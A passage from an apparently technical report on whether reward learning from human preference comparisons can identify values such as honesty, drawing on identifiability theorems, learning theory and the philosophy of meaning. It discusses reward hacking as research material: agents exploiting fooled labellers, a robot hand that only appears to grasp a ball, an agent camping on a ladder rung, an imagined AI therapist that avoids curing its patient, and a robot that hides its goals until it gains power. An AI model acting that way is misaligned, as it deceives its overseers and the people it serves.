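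Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret determine which policies are best, even if the labellers make no mistakes. In the gambling example, a labeller who judges decisions prefers the risky action if a win is worth 11 and the safe one if a win is worth 9, whether or not the risky action happened to win. The two cases now produce different labels, so the learner can tell them apart. The team also collected preferences from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who watched deliveries across a grid with coins, roadblocks and sheep. Regret predicted their choices better than return did, and the reward functions learned with regret led to better policies.

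This approach has to assume that people can recognise the best decision when they see it. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less true where labellers have less expertise, which is where developers would most like help.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

If the learner has to know how people choose, it can't work out both that and what they value from their behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, and the result holds even if the learner knows exactly what a person would do in every situation.

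"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" models a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits if p applied to R produces the observed behaviour. The paper's first result is that every reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner, because we can choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward.

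That planner is silly, but some of the others are not so easy to dismiss. Suppose Ana always picks tea over coffee. Perhaps tea is worth 1 to her and coffee 0, and she picks the drink with the higher value. Or perhaps tea is worth −1 and coffee 0, and she picks the drink with the lower value. In general, for any planner p we can define an opposite planner −p, which does with each reward what p would do with its negative. Then

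(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

A rational person who values R therefore behaves in every situation exactly like a perfectly anti-rational person who values −R. Asking Ana what she likes can't show which she is, because her answers are part of her behaviour, and the anti-rational Ana would also say that she likes tea. A system that maximised −R would always bring her coffee instead of tea.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that the second story is about as complex as the first, so it cannot be rejected as too complicated. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding two minus signs turns a program for (p, R) into a program for (−p, −R), and the reverse is also true, so the two lengths can differ only slightly. Engineers similarly describe the same behaviour as maximising a reward or minimising a cost, and neither description is noticeably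 longer. A prior that favours short programs could slightly favour either the true pair or its mirror image, but no observation would ever add to that advantage.

A second problem is that preferring simpler pairs does little to rule out degenerate ones. For example, one degenerate pair combines a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does with a planner that chooses the largest immediate reward, which implies that the person never makes mistakes. Given any pair that fits, a short program can compute the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward. Another short program can then build the degenerate pair from the behaviour, so the degenerate pair is never much longer than the shortest pair that fits.

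The pair we would recognise as correct is probably longer, because it has to describe our mistakes in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support this last step of their argument with examples like these, and don't claim to prove it. They also concede that the correct pair has the shortest program in some programming language, but someone would have to choose that language because it gave the right answer.

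They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value and what counts as a mistake, and that it can't get these from observation alone. People must share such assumptions, since we often agree about what a stranger wants and when she is being foolish.

### From behaviour to labels

A labelled comparison is also a piece of behaviour, so the theorem applies to it. The mirror image appears as soon as the learner has to estimate how reliable its labellers are. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each labeller a trust value α and put it into the Bradley–Terry formula:

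P(A preferred to B) = σ(α(R(A) − R(B)))

If a labeller's trust value α is 1 and A scores 1 point more than B, the labeller picks A 73% of the time. The same is true if α is −1 and A scores 1 point less. Reversing the signs of the reward and every trust value together changes no prediction, so the labels cannot determine whether higher scores mean better or worse options. Hosseini and colleagues assume that reliable labellers outnumber those who consistently choose the worse option. In simulations where this was true, their method chose the correct signs about 99% of the time.

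The ordinary formula has no α, which amounts to setting it to 1 for everyone. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but a very safe one, because developers ask people to pick the better answer and hardly anyone deliberately picks the worse one. Labelling has an advantage over passive observation here, since the labeller knows the question. The extreme form of the theorem therefore matters little to someone who collects comparisons in good faith.

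More moderate mistakes are harder to rule out. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models a label as the result of three things. If ℓ is the logarithm of the odds that the labeller picks A over B, then

ℓ = η + βΔ.

Δ is the difference in value that the labeller would find after thinking the pair through, β is how much attention the pair gets, and η is a default, such as a lean towards the longer or more confident answer. Labellers who pick A 73% of the time have ℓ = 1. A could be better by 1, with labellers paying full attention and having no default lean (Δ = 1, β = 1, η = 0). The answers could be equally good, with A merely looking better (Δ = 0, η = 1). Or A could be worse by 1, with a lean of 2 towards it outweighing the difference (Δ = −1, β = 1, η = 2). Xing proves that, with suitable defaults, any assignment of values fits any set of choice frequencies. This is the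 equivalent, for comparisons, of Armstrong and Mindermann's first result.

An even split is just as ambiguous, because the two answers may be equally good or one may contain a serious flaw that hardly anyone notices. Xing distinguishes pairs that are hard "because close" from those that are hard "because hidden", but the standard formula treats both as close.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. Labellers prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because C's faults are obvious next to B. If each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores put B above A. No three scores can produce these percentages exactly, and in the closest fit B's large margin over C outweighs its small loss to A.

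A developer could notice this problem, because the log odds around the loop from A to B to C and back should add up to zero, and here they add up to 2. Xing found loops of this kind, larger than chance would explain, in people's votes on the website Chatbot Arena. But some biases can't be detected this way. If labellers like length, and each answer gains a fixed number of points for its length, a single score fits the labels perfectly, but that score includes length as well as the value the labellers intend.

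### Labels from a labeller who is fooled

If the labeller in the vault example always prefers the answer that matches what she believes after watching the video, two explanations can each account for all her labels. She may value honest answers and sometimes have false beliefs about the diamond, or she may value answers that match her beliefs and make no mistakes.

These explanations predict the same label for every pair of answers about every video, including videos with a perfect fake, so even ten billion comparisons would not favour either. If anything, simplicity favours the second, since it doesn't have to describe when thieves succeed in fooling people.

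A developer who uses the ordinary formula is in a worse position, because the formula does not account for labellers' false beliefs. Suppose she compares a scoring function for honesty with one for agreement with the labeller, and under each function the labeller has a 95% chance of picking the answer with the higher score. On easy videos the two functions agree, so the labels do not change the odds between them. On a video with an undetected fake, the labeller picks "It is still there". That label has a probability of 95% under the agreement function and 5% under the honesty function, so the odds shift by a factor of 19 towards agreement. After ten such labels, they have shifted by a factor of about six trillion. Leaving out the hard videos would prevent this, but the two functions would then be tied again.

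Real labellers have made this sort of mistake. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts an early experiment in which people rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only between the ball and the camera. Lang and Forré suggest treating the reward as a response to what the person believed they saw. If we know that they thought the hand was holding the ball, we can infer from their approval that they like grasping, and then reward actual grasping.

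In the formal version, an evaluator's rating is the sum of the values of the features the evaluator believes are present. In one example, the evaluator rates four pieces of computer code, and the relevant features are a security vulnerability, a syntax error, simplicity and validity. One piece is valid but has a vulnerability, which the evaluator misses. Since the evaluator never sees a vulnerability, its value never enters a rating, and a reward function that awards points for vulnerabilities fits the feedback as well as the true one does.

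Adding a fifth piece of code can resolve the ambiguity. It has the same features as the flawed piece, but this time the evaluator spots the vulnerability. Suppose the evaluator rates it −15, having rated the piece with the missed flaw 5. A learner given what the evaluator noticed can subtract one rating from the other to find that a vulnerability is worth −20, then correct the earlier rating from 5 to −15. A learner designed as if the evaluator sees everything could not reconcile the two ratings, because they apply to the same features. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the features people believe they see vary enough for the learner to solve for each value in this way.

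They assume that the learner knows the list of features and what the evaluator believes about each one. For the vault, this knowledge is not enough if the list contains both "correct" and "believed by the labeller". A labeller who believes an answer takes it to be correct, so when she labels it she finds either both features or neither. The learner can therefore infer only the sum of the two values from her labels. A value of 1 for "correct" and 0 for "believed" fits the labels as well as the reverse does. The learner can identify honesty only if someone has left "believed by the labeller" off the list.

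Showing a labeller how the fake fooled an earlier viewer does not separate the two features, because she cannot know that she is mistaken about a case while she is labelling it. She will now prefer "It is gone", which the earlier viewer would have rejected. Her preference rules out "what that viewer believes", but "what the present labeller believes" still fits, because she has now learned the truth.

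Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to write down a person's beliefs exactly. They prove that a looser model of those beliefs is enough if it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They propose building it from the internal representations of a large pretrained model. Whether those representations contain the right concepts is an empirical question.

### Treating means as ends

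People can also see a trajectory correctly and still be wrong about where it leads. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine a robot searching a grid for treasure. A labeller who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around may approve when the robot walks away from the treasure towards the left edge, because she expects it to reappear on the right. If the learner interprets her approval as if she knew that the grid doesn't wrap around, it will infer that she values something on the left.

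Marklund and Van Roy propose that labellers judge a trajectory by adding the reward earned along it to their own estimate of the reward that will follow from its last position. The learner fits both at once, without assuming that the estimate is right. In a simulation on a five-by-five grid, two artificial labellers had the same goal, but only one believed that the grid wrapped around. They made different choices, yet the method recovered the same reward function from each. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when the compared trajectories ended in the same place, because the estimates of future reward then cancel out.

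This works because the false belief concerns only the future. The method assumes that the labeller knows what happened during the trajectory, but the person watching the vault doesn't.

Ordinary reward learning doesn't make even this separation. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that wrongly assumes she enjoys them will cook her more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream. In the paper's terms, a person wants a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else.

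When labellers compare single steps from the same starting point, the starting point's reward cancels, and the choice depends on how promising the two destinations look. A learner that interprets these choices as comparisons of reward will treat promising destinations as rewarding in themselves. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data of this kind, the learned reward equals the anticipated future value plus a constant.

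This can go badly even though the system would be drawn towards things that people consider progress, as the paper's main example shows. The example has three states. The common state scores 0, and an agent that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability, say 1% per step. The agent then reaches an instrumental state, which scores −1 and where it can stay indefinitely. From there it can move to the terminal goal, which scores 100 and immediately returns it to the common state.

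A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward is right everywhere except that it gives the instrumental state 5 points instead of −1. Staying there forever earns 5 learned points per step, while completing cycles earns only 105/102, or about 1.03. So the agent stays, and its true score is −1 per step, the worst possible. The paper proves that mixing even a little value into reward has this effect when the terminal goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

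In the robot's corridor, a bonus for progress did no harm because the robot had to give it back. Here the agent collects the bonus again at every step. Marklund and colleagues discuss a similar result from an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, and a reward function learned from people's feedback gave points for being high on the ladder. The trained agent stayed at the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps arranging short, successful periods of abstention but never cures the patient, because a cured patient would leave.

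Labellers who value honesty may favour answers with citations because they expect cited claims to be true. A reward model that scores answers on the citations themselves would give a high score to an answer with a dozen references that don't support it.

### Where the missing assumptions come from

All these repairs add information about labellers that the comparisons don't contain. Some of it is easy to get, because developers write the instructions and can ask labellers to judge the decision rather than its result. Knox and colleagues suspect that training and the labelling interface can influence which one labellers judge. The instructions are also the reason to believe labellers are trying to pick the better answer.

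A second kind of measurement can supply other assumptions. Xing uses data from a perceptual task to show that response times and eye movements carry information beyond the choice itself. If a reward model has to learn both the average value of each answer and how widely that value varies, comparisons can't determine both. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that labels recording whether single answers clear two fixed thresholds can. Such labels don't help with the diamond if the labeller believes it is still there.

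Developers can learn when labellers are fooled by staging cases whose answers they already know. They can plant a vulnerability in some code, or swap the diamond themselves, and see which labellers notice. This is probably the best source of evidence about labellers' mistakes, and it is independent of the labels. But people can only stage tricks they have thought of, and a capable system might find others.

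Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think that error-free models of human behaviour will never be realistic, and therefore ask how much error a learner can tolerate. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors about reward, but better models reduced them. These results suggest that improving the models gradually may help, but in the three-state example even a small error about reward was enough to produce the worst possible behaviour.

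A developer who asked her labellers for the more honest answer has good reason to think they meant honesty rather than agreement with their own views, because she knows what she asked for and understands people. A learner that receives only the comparisons has neither the request nor that understanding. Unless the developer finds some other way to rule out agreement, the learner has no basis for favouring honesty as the intended concept.

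## The view that comparisons suffice once the candidates are limited

Gronesty, quonesty and the anti-rational Ana are easy to construct because nothing limits which candidates the learner may consider. Economists and learning theorists usually start by fixing a hypothesis class, the set of functions the learner may choose from, and then ask how much data it takes to find the true one. Their answers are often encouraging, and many have been proved.

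### Recovering a preference from choices

*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2021) contains some of the most general results. In its setup, an experimenter, Alice, offers a subject, Bob, a series of pairs of options, and Bob has to pick one from each pair. The options might be lotteries, baskets of goods or payments on different dates. Alice wants to learn Bob's preference over all the options, including those she never offers.

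Alice can't infer Bob's preferences from his choices without restricting the preferences she considers. Bob has to pick something even when he doesn't care, so a pick shows only that he likes that option at least as much as the other one. If Alice allows that Bob may be indifferent between all the options, no choice he makes can rule that out.

Chambers and colleagues exclude it by requiring local strictness. A preference is locally strict if, whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options x′ and y′, arbitrarily close to x and y, such that x′ is strictly better than y′. Someone who always prefers more money meets this condition, because a slightly larger sum is always strictly better. Someone who is indifferent between all sums above $100 does not, because no sum near $200 is strictly better than any sum near $150. The condition allows Bob to be indifferent between two particular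 options, but not between all the options in a region.

Local strictness alone is not enough. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and Bob prefers larger numbers. A rival preference ranks 1/1000 lowest and larger numbers higher from there up, but ranks 0 level with 1. It agrees with Bob about any two numbers above 1/1000. As long as Alice never offers 0, some rival of this kind fits all of Bob's choices, with its turning point below the smallest number she has offered. As the turning point moves towards 0, these rivals approach a preference on which 0 is as good as any other number, although Bob likes 0 least. This resembles "grue", because the rival departs from Bob's preference only in comparisons involving numbers Alice has not offered.

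Chambers and colleagues block it by requiring the class to be closed, which means that if preferences in the class approach a limit, that limit is also in the class. The limit in this example is not locally strict, so the class of all locally strict preferences is not closed, and Alice needs a narrower class. For baskets of goods, she can assume that Bob prefers more of everything and that his preference meets a weak form of transitivity.

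Alice's experiments must also be exhaustive, meaning that the options she offers come arbitrarily close to every possible option and that she eventually offers Bob every pair of them. Under these conditions, her estimates converge to a single preference as the choices accumulate, no matter which of the preferences that fit his choices she picks at each stage. If Bob has been choosing by a preference in the class, the estimates converge to his.

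Convergence implies that if Bob strictly prefers x to y, Alice's estimates will eventually rank x above y, but the theorem gives no bound on how many choices this takes. After any finite experiment she has only an approximation, and other preferences may fit Bob's choices just as well.

A second theorem covers the case where Bob makes mistakes. Alice now draws the pairs at random and chooses the preference in the class that contradicts the fewest of his choices. Her estimate still converges in probability if Bob picks the option he prefers more than half the time. She doesn't need to know how his mistakes arise, which is an advantage over results that assume the Bradley–Terry formula. However, this method may require a lot of data. For lotteries over three prizes, if Bob's error rate stays below some fixed level under one half, halving the error in the estimate multiplies the paper's upper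 bound on the number of choices needed by 2^16, or 65,536.

The condition about mistakes fails in the vault, where a perfect fake fools the labeller every time. Her choices follow a consistent preference for answers that match her beliefs. If that preference is in the class, the estimates will approach it.

The theorem also relies on continuity, which lets Alice infer Bob's view of an option from his view of its neighbours. This is reasonable for money, where a cent rarely matters. What counts as a neighbour is less obvious among written answers, since adding "not" can turn an honest answer into a lie. A developer could choose a representation in which answers that differ in honesty lie far apart, but she would be building some of the concept into it.

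Even a complete ranking leaves open how much Bob values each option. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering utility*, point out that a sequence of utility functions can fit more and more of his choices and still converge to the wrong function, even when theory permits only one utility function of the relevant kind for each preference. They prove that this does not happen in a broad family of models of choice between bets, using the assumption that a bet is better if it pays more whatever happens.

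### One unknown weight

A stricter class can make learning much faster. Suppose that an answer gets one mark for accuracy and another for brevity, and that its score is

w × accuracy + (1 − w) × brevity,

where w is an unknown number between 0 and 1. A labeller compares two answers, of which the first is a marks more accurate and the second is b marks briefer. She prefers the first if wa > (1 − w)b, or equivalently if w > b/(a + b).

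If a and b are equal, her reply shows whether w is above or below ½. If it is above, a pair with a = 1 and b = 3 shows whether w is also above ¾. Each well-chosen, error-free comparison halves the interval that contains w, so ten of them reduce it to 1/1024 of its original length. The interval never shrinks to a point, but the learner seldom needs the exact value of w. Knowing that w lies between 0.700 and 0.701 is enough to predict the labeller's verdict on any pair whose tipping point, b/(a + b), falls outside that range.

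In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) extend this method to any number of features and find that the number of questions needed grows only a little faster than the number of features. They also show that a learner can learn nothing from badly chosen pairs. If one answer in every pair is both more accurate and briefer, the labeller prefers it whatever w is, so a learner could predict every label perfectly without knowing anything about w.

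Because labellers make mistakes, the last few halvings take many more comparisons. If two answers differ in score by 0.001, a labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry formula picks the better one 50.025% of the time, and detecting that preference reliably takes about 16 million repetitions. Ge and colleagues handle mistakes by repeating each question and trusting a clear majority. If there is none, they conclude that the weights are already close to the tipping point and move on. Repeating questions corrects for random mistakes but not for mistakes that most labellers share.

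### A finite list of candidates

A simple theorem covers randomly drawn pairs. Schapire and Mittal (2013), in *COS 511*, lecture notes from Princeton, prove it for any class H that contains a finite number |H| of hypotheses. For comparisons, each hypothesis gives a verdict on every pair, and one of them is true. Someone draws m pairs independently from a single distribution and labels them without error, and the learner returns any hypothesis that fits all the labels. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, this hypothesis will be wrong about no more than a fraction ε of new pairs from the same distribution, provided that

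m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

A hypothesis that is wrong about more than a fraction ε of pairs fits one random label with probability less than 1 − ε. It fits all m labels with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the probability that any of them fits all m labels is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula for the number of labels.

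For a class of 2^20 hypotheses (a little over a million), with ε and δ both set at 0.01, ln|H| is about 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.61. The learner therefore needs 18.47/0.01, or about 1,847 examples. Doubling the class adds only 69 more. The datasets that developers collect are large by this standard.

The class can even be infinite. In the example above, w can take infinitely many values, but m pairs have at most m tipping points, which divide the interval into at most m + 1 pieces. All the values in one piece produce the same labels, so the class can label the m pairs in at most m + 1 ways. Schapire and Mittal explain that a class is learnable if the number of labellings it can produce grows slowly in this way. If it can produce all 2^m possible labellings, however large m is, learning is impossible. Goodman's puzzle arises in such a class, where both verdicts on the next pair always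 fit the labels so far.

*Lecture-06*, from the Indian Institute of Science, lists two conditions: the true concept must be among the candidates, and new cases must come from the same distribution as the training cases.

The second condition means that ε is an average over that distribution. If one video in a thousand contains a perfect fake, a hypothesis that is wrong about every fake has an error rate of only 0.1%, well within the 1% allowed. Even a tiny class doesn't solve this problem. If the class contains just two hypotheses, "the honest answer" and "the answer the labeller believes", the formula requires 530 examples. But if the training distribution contains no fakes, both hypotheses fit all 530 labels and have an error rate of zero, so the learner may return either one. The guarantee holds, but it covers only videos without fakes. Labels from the training distribution can't rule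 out gronesty for the same reason, since it differs from honesty only on prompts outside that distribution.

When the class of hypotheses may not contain the true one, the learner needs more examples and gets a weaker guarantee. It looks for the hypothesis that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Slides from the University of Wisconsin give the number of examples needed as (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(2ε²), which is about 92,000 for the same million hypotheses. The learner can then expect its hypothesis to have an error rate on new pairs at most one percentage point higher than on the training pairs, but that rate could still be high if the hypothesis did badly in training.

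### Weighing values learned separately

Recent work on human values also uses weighted sums. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) first learn a reward function for each value from comparisons that concern only that value, then infer from a person's behaviour how much weight that person gives to each one. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, adopts weighted sums because they are simple and interpretable.

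The 2026 paper illustrates the method with a driver who gives efficiency twice as much weight as sustainability. A short route through a congested city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the motorway. The driver therefore takes the motorway, although it scores worse on efficiency, which she cares about more.

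This result depends on the units. If the sustainability scores were half as large, the same weights would give −4.6 for the city and −4.8 for the motorway, and the driver would choose the city. A weight means little until someone fixes the scale of each value, and verdicts of "better" and "worse" don't fix that scale unless it can be inferred from the pattern of mistakes. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore use graded comparisons, which record how much better one option is. They prove that if a value's reward is a weighted sum of p known features, graded comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories can be enough to recover the reward.

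They tested the method on simulated people. In one task, firefighters weighed professional practice against saving lives above all else. The method recovered their weights to within 0.002 and predicted more than 99% of their comparisons. In another, drivers chose routes on a map of Shanghai. One driver had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the method returned 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. It still reproduced the driver's routes and predicted 95% of comparisons between random routes. Roads that save time on this map also tend to save fuel, so different weights lead to the same choices. Much as with hearts and kidneys, the world the learner observes lacks the evidence that would separate efficiency from sustainability.

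A learner can also predict comparisons accurately but learn rewards that produce poor policies. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, grouped simulated people with similar weights. In a firefighter task, a learner with a fixed set of comparisons predicted 91.5% of unseen comparisons correctly. But the policies trained on its rewards scored 0 on a measure of how well they achieved the best available trade-offs, while policies trained on the true rewards scored 40.5. The team then let the learner request comparisons of trajectories that its own policies produced during training. Its accuracy rose to 96.8% and its policies scored 39.0. The fixed comparisons had provided fairly good information about the kinds of trajectory they contained, but a policy reaches other kinds during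 training.

The simulated people in both papers combine their values as a weighted sum, so the correct value concept is among the candidates by design. Real people may not combine values this way. As the first paper acknowledges, someone may put efficiency first on the open road and sustainability first in a crowded neighbourhood. No single set of weights can represent that.

Both papers also start from a list of values and assume that people nearly agree on what each one means. Weights can determine how much honesty counts relative to politeness. But the honesty scores would still come from labellers judging which of two answers is more honest, and "the answer the labeller believes" fits those judgements as well as it did before.

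### A driver's test for values

If the candidates are limited, a developer may be able to check a finished system with only a few questions. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare this to a driver's test. They count a robot as aligned if everything it does is optimal under the human's reward function. They assume that the robot acts optimally under some reward function, and that both functions are weighted sums of the same features. The robot's weights can differ from the human's as long as they satisfy certain inequalities, and asking the robot which of two trajectories it prefers can check one of these inequalities.

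One example is a robot that crosses an island. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal, and loses 1 for each ordinary cell it visits and 50 for each water cell. Two questions are enough to verify any robot in the class. The tester asks whether it would rather go to the goal than visit more ordinary cells, and whether it would rather visit ordinary cells than water cells.

Brown and colleagues' result assumes that the robot follows one fixed weighted sum of features everywhere, which lets the tester extrapolate from its answers. This assumption is why the result seems to contradict Arvan's claim that no finite test can show how a system will behave in untested situations. A robot that hides its goals until it has power violates the assumption, unless the shared features include power. Brown and colleagues agree that exact verification is impossible when the tester can only ask what the robot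 would do in particular states, because the robot might act differently the next time.

They also tried the approach in a driving simulator. When a simulated human supplied the preferences, the best tests, one with only six questions, classified robots with 100% accuracy. In a pilot study with labels from real people, accuracy was 72%. Real preferences may not have fitted the class, or the labels may have been too few or too noisy.

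### What the choice of class decides

A sceptic can accept all these theorems and reply that whoever chose the class supplied most of the information. In the toy problem from the start of the report, an answer may or may not be accurate, polite, brief and sourced. Suppose the developer decides that each of these four features adds a fixed positive amount to an answer's score. Only 336 of the nearly 21 trillion strict rankings are then possible. Counting all the rankings showed that a plan needs at least 45 comparisons to guarantee finding the right one, but the same argument applied to 336 rankings gives a lower bound of only nine. Singling out one of all the rankings takes about 44 bits of information, and the developer has supplied 36 of them before anyone labels a pair.

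Those 36 bits include judgments about value. For example, the class implies that politeness always improves an answer, and by the same amount whether the answer is true or false. If the labeller thinks a polite lie is worse than a blunt one, her ranking is not among the 336, and the learner cannot find it however many comparisons she makes.

Learning theorists can reply that all learning requires such a choice. If every way of labelling the remaining pairs is equally likely, any guess about the next pair has a 50% chance of being right, no matter how many labels the learner has seen. The sceptic's objection therefore applies to learning from any kind of example, not only from comparisons.

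Developers can also test some of their choices. Suppose the labeller prefers a polite true answer to a blunt true one, but a blunt lie to a polite lie. No fixed bonus or penalty for politeness can produce both preferences, so two error-free labels are enough to reject the whole class of 336. A developer can instead start with a broad class and see whether the estimates move towards a narrower one. Chambers and colleagues suggest this for people who choose between payments at different dates. Alice does not have to assume that Bob discounts the future at a constant rate, because her estimates will eventually show it if he does.

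Such tests compare the class with the labels, so they mislead when the labels are wrong. If a developer excludes the hypothesis "believed by the labeller" from the class, labels on easy videos will never give her a reason to reconsider. But if she adds videos with fakes that fool the labeller, no hypothesis about honesty will fit the new labels, while the excluded one will fit all of them. If she judges the class by how well it fits the labels, she will restore that hypothesis, and the learner will choose it.

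## The view that the learner's own concepts close the gap

In the learning theorists' results, someone else decides which concepts the learner may consider. A learner might instead already have its own concepts, and if honesty is among them, the labels only need to single it out. The usual objection comes from a 2008 essay, which argues that a machine is very unlikely to draw the boundaries of our value concepts where we do.

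### Smiling faces

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, asked whether such a machine would cover the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley-faces. Hibbard replied in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that even simple neural networks can learn to distinguish a tiny smiley-face from a human face. He added that Yudkowsky's scenario contradicts itself, because the machine is clever enough to control the galaxy but not to see the difference.

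Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, grants that a smiley-face and a smiling person are easy to tell apart, since any program can check whether two images have the same pixels. Deciding which new images count as smiles is a different task. Suppose the training data contain three smiles labelled positive, and some frowns, two cats, a boat and a car labelled negative. The learner can later class a molecular smiley-face with the smiles or with everything else, and either choice fits every label. So the machine in the story need not be stupid to count both a smiley-face and a person as smiling. It can register every difference between them, much as we say that the Mona Lisa is smiling although she is only paint.

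Yudkowsky then counts the possible concepts. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 such images, a number with 19,729 digits. A concept sorts every image into one of two groups, so there are 2^(2^65,536) concepts. Each label rules out half of the remaining concepts, and a learner with no preference among them would need a label for every possible image. Yudkowsky concludes that learning from labelled examples is "almost entirely a matter of inductive bias", and that a machine's bias may not match ours.

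So far the argument is Goodman's, applied to images instead of emeralds. Yudkowsky also gives a reason to expect trouble with values in particular. He calls "smile", in the sense Hibbard needs, an "unnatural category", because its boundary depends on many other things we want. Hibbard excludes molecular smiley-faces without thinking about it because nobody wants a galaxy full of them. Another example is the case of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a public dispute. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether ending her life support was murder. Nobody was on life support then, so the considerations that matter in her case did not affect any of the labels.

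Parts of the essay are now dated. When asked whether a galaxy of molecular smiley-faces would be a good way to make people happy, current language models answer that it would not. Yudkowsky also mocked the idea of getting a chess player by training a network on won and lost games, but strong chess programs now rely on neural networks. The essay is still right that nothing in Hibbard's training data favours the boundary he wants. If a learner finds that boundary anyway, something about the world or the learner must explain it.

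### More and less natural properties

David Lewis looked for it in the world. If any collection of things, however odd, shares a property, then green things share one and so do grue things. Lewis wrote that properties, on that conception, "carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*). His *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) therefore distinguishes properties by how natural they are. Things that share a highly natural property really resemble each other, while things that share an unnatural one may have little in common. Green is more natural than grue, and plus is more natural than quus.

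Lewis later used this ranking to answer Hilary Putnam, who argued that countless ways of matching words to things would make everything a speaker says true. Lewis replied that some of these matches are better than others, because a word refers to the most natural candidate that fits its use. Philosophers call this idea reference magnetism.

The appeal to naturalness offers an answer to Kripke's sceptic. A labeller means honesty rather than quonesty because honesty is more natural, even if nothing in her mind or her past separates them. If fit and naturalness both count, she can mean a natural concept that agrees with 95% of her verdicts rather than a contrived one that agrees with all of them. Labellers who prefer confident falsehoods can then mean honesty and be wrong about which answers are honest, which a strict dispositionalist could not allow.

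Philosophers disagree about whether Lewis held quite this view. In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson treats "meaning = use plus naturalness" as a fallible rule of thumb for Lewis's theory, not the theory itself. Other philosophers doubt that the ranking exists. They think we project our own concerns and purposes onto the world when we call one property more natural than another, a view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*. This doubt is more pressing for "honest" than for "green" or "plus", because it is hard to say what all honest answers have in common apart from their importance to people.

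Even if Lewis was right about all of this, his view settles only what the labeller's word refers to, not what the network learns. It would help a developer only if natural properties were also the ones that learners find.

### Why different learners might find the same concepts

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that the learner's own concepts will often close the gap. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) uses trees as an example. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all there is to know about its trees, but no part of the simulation would stand for "tree". In neural networks that learn only to predict their data, however, researchers often find a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees. They find this across many kinds of network.

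Wentworth explains this by proposing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about a thing that matters far away from it. A tree's height and species make a difference at the other end of the forest, but the exact position of a molecule in its bark makes no predictable difference there, because random movements in the air obscure its effects. Any system that can't track every molecule, whoever built it, will do best to keep the summary.

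Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of this into a theorem. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different hidden quantities. A hidden quantity is natural if it accounts for everything that separate parts of the observations have in common and can be worked out from any one part alone. Their standard example is a gas that has settled to an even temperature. A thermometer in either half of the container gives the temperature. Once we know it, we can learn nothing more about the molecules in one half by examining those in the other.

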